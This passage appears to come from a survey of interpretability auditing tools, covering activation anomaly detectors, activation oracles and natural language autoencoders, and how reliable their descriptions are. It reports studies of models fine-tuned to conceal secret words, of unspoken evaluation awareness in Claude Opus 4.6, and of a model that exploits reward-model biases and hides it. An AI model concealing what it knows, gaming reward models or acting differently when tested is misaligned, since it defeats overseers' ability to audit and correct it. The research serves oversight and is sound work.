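| Detector | Layers read | Numbers in each Gaussian | Trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | All | One per layer | Up to 4,000, with correct answers for the probes |
| Min and colleagues | All | 28 to 48 | 200 |
| Feng and colleagues | Last layer of a guard model | 3,584 | Safe conversations from a set of 85,164 |
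| Keenan and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline | 8 | The model's full width | 4,409, with shrinkage |

Min and colleagues' detector is the easiest to fit with read-only access. Its reference activations take up about 54 MB for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and it needs no labels beyond the judgement that the inputs are harmless.

That judgement is difficult because it has to cover how the model produced its outputs as well as whether they were right. Bob's rule gives the correct answer to some questions, so a user who built a trusted set by checking answers could include cases where the model was following the faulty rule. The detector would then learn to treat the rule as normal. It is safer to choose trusted inputs by their source, such as one that has been audited, and to make them as varied in language, topic, difficulty and expected answer as the inputs the detector will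 be used on.

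## Reader models that describe activations in words

A reader model is a language model that takes activations from another model, the target, as part of its input, and either answers a question about them or describes them freely. Its output is text, whereas an anomaly detector outputs a distance, which gives little clue about what is unusual in an input. The user of a reader model needs no labels and can ask about anything. However, the reader model can write a plausible answer that doesn't come from the activations, and researchers have worked for much of 2026 on ways to tell when this happens.

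### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Suppose a user wants to know what a target model encodes about a person after the prompt "My name is Maria Silva". The user sends the prompt, reads the activation v at the last position of layer 18, and writes a separate prompt for the reader, such as "Layer 18: ? What is this person's favourite food?" The first question mark is a placeholder. In the design from *Activation Oracles*, software adds the activation to the reader's residual stream at the placeholder, after the reader's second layer:

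h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the reader's own vector at that position. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, and an activation of (0, 200) changes h to (3, 9). An activation of (0, 20) gives the same result, so the reader receives an activation's direction but not its length. When there are several activations, each has its own placeholder.

This step writes only to the reader, which the user runs, so read access to the target is enough. But most readers start as copies of the target, so a user without the target's weights needs a supplied reader or one built from a different model.

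A supplied reader can still work after moderate changes to the target model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that readers trained on an original model reconstruct the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions almost as well as those of the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used supplied readers on twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a word, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions.

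Readers built from a different model have performed poorly so far. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a reader based on Ministral 8B to interpret activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On six kinds of simple fact, such as a country's currency, it was right 8% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a reader based on Llama itself. They also fitted a linear translation from Llama's activations to Ministral's and gave the translated activations to an untrained Ministral, which again scored 8%. An untrained copy of Llama scored only 12% at the same layer, so poor translation was not the only problem. A user with read-only access could carry out either procedure, but neither is accurate enough to rely on yet.

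### Activation Oracles

Pan and colleagues introduced the underlying task, LatentQA, in 2024. They gave a model a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a reader to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

*Activation Oracles* trains its readers on these questions and two further tasks. In the first, the reader answers yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, which needs no labels, the reader receives 1 to 20 consecutive activations and predicts up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. This context-prediction task supplied about 600,000 of the million training examples.

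The training activations came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model, and most tests used the middle one. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models used to test the logit lens, asking one direct question about the activations from a whole prompt. The oracles named the secret word far more often than the lens did. On the encoded instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best lens method scored 52%, but prompting attacks did much better than either.

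A second test used six models fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. The oracle received the activation differences between each fine-tuned model and its original, with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An investigating agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. An agent that used Patchscope and steering, as Minder and colleagues had, also scored about 2. A reader model can therefore replace the two steps in their method that need write access.

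*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) examined which activations an oracle should read. On Qwen3-8B, the best single layer was 62% of the way through the model, and reading five neighbouring layers together worked better. Reading more token positions can also help. When the original oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation and 2.10 when it read the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

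### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training questions must have known answers, which limits what the questions can cover. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, avoid this limit by training on reconstruction error instead. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation h in words, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an estimate ĥ. The two models learn together to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

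The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through the separate words it outputs. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description and (1, 0) from another. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

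Unmodified copies of the target model wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. The summaries listed features of a passage that a language model might use to predict what comes next. The reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning. A penalty for drifting from the first stage's style helps keep the descriptions readable.

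The team read activations from a layer two-thirds of the way through Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. About 95% of the training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from the post-training of earlier Claude models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a smaller version based on Qwen3-8B, which used 500,000 activations for the first stage and 128,000 for the second, with eight descriptions of each.

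A trained verbaliser needs only one activation to write a description, but describing many activations takes a lot of computation. Each description can run to about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript could require generating about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations in a window and describing the average. This made secret words harder to find, because the descriptions named them mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. But it made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage.

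### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find evaluation awareness that the model did not express. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model found a clear reference to testing in any of the descriptions. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

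By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, as in "Consistent with swebench task format" for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If awareness appeared in the descriptions of 1% of a transcript's tokens, a sample of 50 would find it about 40% of the time. This may partly explain why the measure found less awareness than the model openly expressed in a scenario about blackmail, where the responses were thousands of tokens long. Sampling was not the only problem, however, because awareness was also missing from the descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of it.

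Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is being tested, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The team also computed a direction by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched control prompt. Adding this direction to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

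*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic certainly changes both. The steering result is harder to attribute to format, because the contrast was an announcement of a test, but it mainly shows that the verbaliser can report such an announcement once someone has added it to the activations.

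The verbaliser could also infer on its own that the target is being tested. It started as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it can presumably recognise SWE-bench problems. If an activation encodes only a bug report from a particular software project, the verbaliser might recognise the benchmark even if the target had not. The team considers this less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives one activation instead of the whole transcript, but accepts that it is possible in principle. The results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 encodes something that separates tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it believes it is being tested.

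### How often the descriptions are wrong

The verbaliser is rewarded for reconstruction, whether or not its claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. They ran it on known texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

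Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use as a test of individual claims. These checks cover only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning have no text to be compared with, so errors in them may be more or less common.

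Rewarding a verbaliser directly for making true claims can make its descriptions vaguer. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer of them by writing vague descriptions such as "academic event or presentation announcement". Adding the penalty only for a short final stage made claims about the text substantially more accurate and increased vagueness much less.

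Oracles have similar problems. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), a judge rated 49% of the oracle's answers about a model's reasoning as vague or generic. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle gave 10 and 12 for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helps filter out errors. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only items where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the items. Out of 1,000 items, the user would get about 183 correct answers, compared with 466 without the filter. The filter also doesn't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently, such as answering 10 to every sum.

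### Does the reader need the activations?

A reader model's correct answer can still be useless if the user could have got it from the prompt. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be found in a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. They argue that earlier tests of reader models could be passed without privileged information.

In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B received the original text and the question but no activations. It got 64% of the simple facts right, the same as the LatentQA reader that received activations. Ministral 8B got 68% right from the text alone, compared with 61% for the reader with activations. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the text.

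To test whether a reader could be recovering the text from the activations, they trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a prompt from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstruction to ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%, while the LatentQA reader scored 61% from the same layer. Recovering the text would therefore be enough to explain the reader's score, though this does not prove that the reader works that way.

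The third experiment used a target model fine-tuned on facts about fictional people. In one version of the data, each person's details matched what their name suggests. Another version shuffled the details among the people, and the last used invented names and details. The table shows how often answers about a person's country were correct.

| Facts planted in the target | Text only | Reader with activations |
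|---|---|---|
| Match what the name suggests | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled between people | 2% | 3% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess the country from the name. On targets trained with shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target had learned. In a reversed test, where the reader had learned the invented facts and the target had not, the reader still gave those facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but a reader would have to know the invented answers even to guess them.

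The zeros in the table could also have occurred because the planted facts were hard for any method to read. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe averaged only 25%, again with at most ten possible answers. So the experiment shows that readers can report their own knowledge as if it were the target's, but not that they always do.

### Same words, different states

Jakkli and colleagues looked for cases where the oracle could not get the answer from the text. They gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number, and found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning on both kinds. The model had different information each time, but the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

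They also asked the oracle about topics that Qwen refuses to discuss, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, without giving it any activations. It revealed censored facts more readily than it did with activations. Its training had apparently weakened the refusals it inherited from Qwen, so an auditor could easily mistake the oracle's own knowledge for information read from the target's activations.

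In a more encouraging test, the researchers weakly steered the target model towards the concept of a pirate. This barely changed its text, and a language model that read only the text did not detect the steering. The oracle detected it, which it could not have done by recovering the text from the activations.

Bauer and colleagues responded by making the training questions harder to answer from text. A language model splits a chain of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should not be answerable from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. This change produced the largest single improvement in their oracle. They also argue that some poor results came from the way answers were scored. On a test for flattery of the user, the original oracle nearly always answered "no", which gave an accuracy of 50%, but comparing its scores for "yes"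 and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. Scoring does not obviously explain the AUC of 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported on their own test of flattery, and it is not relevant to the phrases with identical tokens.

Descriptions of activations can be more useful than the original text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text, for nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question. This is evidence that the descriptions contain information that is hard to get by prompting. But unlike Qwen, the verbaliser had been trained to write about a text's features. Training another copy to write similar descriptions from the text alone could separate the effect of that training from the effect of the activations.

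### Descriptions that do not explain behaviour

Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. For example, a quotation from the prompt might allow a good reconstruction but reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether readers help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and asked whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Opus could also question an activation oracle, read natural language autoencoder descriptions or look up sparse-autoencoder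 features, all with read-only access.

None of these tools improved the predictor's accuracy over reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores rose early in training, but neither longer training nor better verbalisers improved them further. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. If so, a better reader would not help, and the user would learn more by editing the prompt and running the model again.

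### A fact planted in the weights

The most convincing test uses a fact that only the target knows. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to associate Maria Silva with the board game mancala, using a random pairing so that the name gives no hint. They then take activations from the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and ask a reader, trained before the fine-tuning, for her favourite board game. The reader's answer means little without several comparisons:

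| What the reader receives | Result if it reads the planted fact |
|---|---|
| Activations from the fine-tuned model | "Mancala" |
| The text of the prompt, without activations | No better than guessing |
| Activations from the original model on the same prompt | No better than guessing |
| Activations from a copy that learned "chess" instead | "Chess" |

The second row tests whether the reader is guessing from the name, and the third tests whether it is guessing from a name recovered from the activations. The last row checks that the answer depends on what the target knows. For claims that models can report their own states, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly requires that the input alone not reveal the answer.

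*Activation Oracles* used a similar design. It fine-tuned models on shuffled facts about 100 fictional people and tested oracles trained only on the original models. On open-ended questions, the oracles' accuracy was about 14% for the open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Many of the facts were shared by only three to five people, so giving the same answer for everyone would usually be right 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles were therefore probably reading some of the planted facts, and did better than Li and colleagues' readers. But they missed most of the facts, even though the fine-tuned models could give more than 80% of them when asked directly.

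An audit can succeed without passing this kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included fake research on the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with a verbaliser could discover this without seeing the training data, and some of the verbaliser's descriptions named the fictional study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so this information could have come from its own weights. The descriptions are good enough for an auditor, who wants to find out what the model has learned, but they are not clean evidence that the activations encoded the study.

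Training a reader on the suspect model can also make the reader less accurate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested oracles on copies of Qwen3-8B that concealed a secret word. For copies trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. A supplied reader trained on the original model may therefore be the better choice for auditing a fine-tuned copy.
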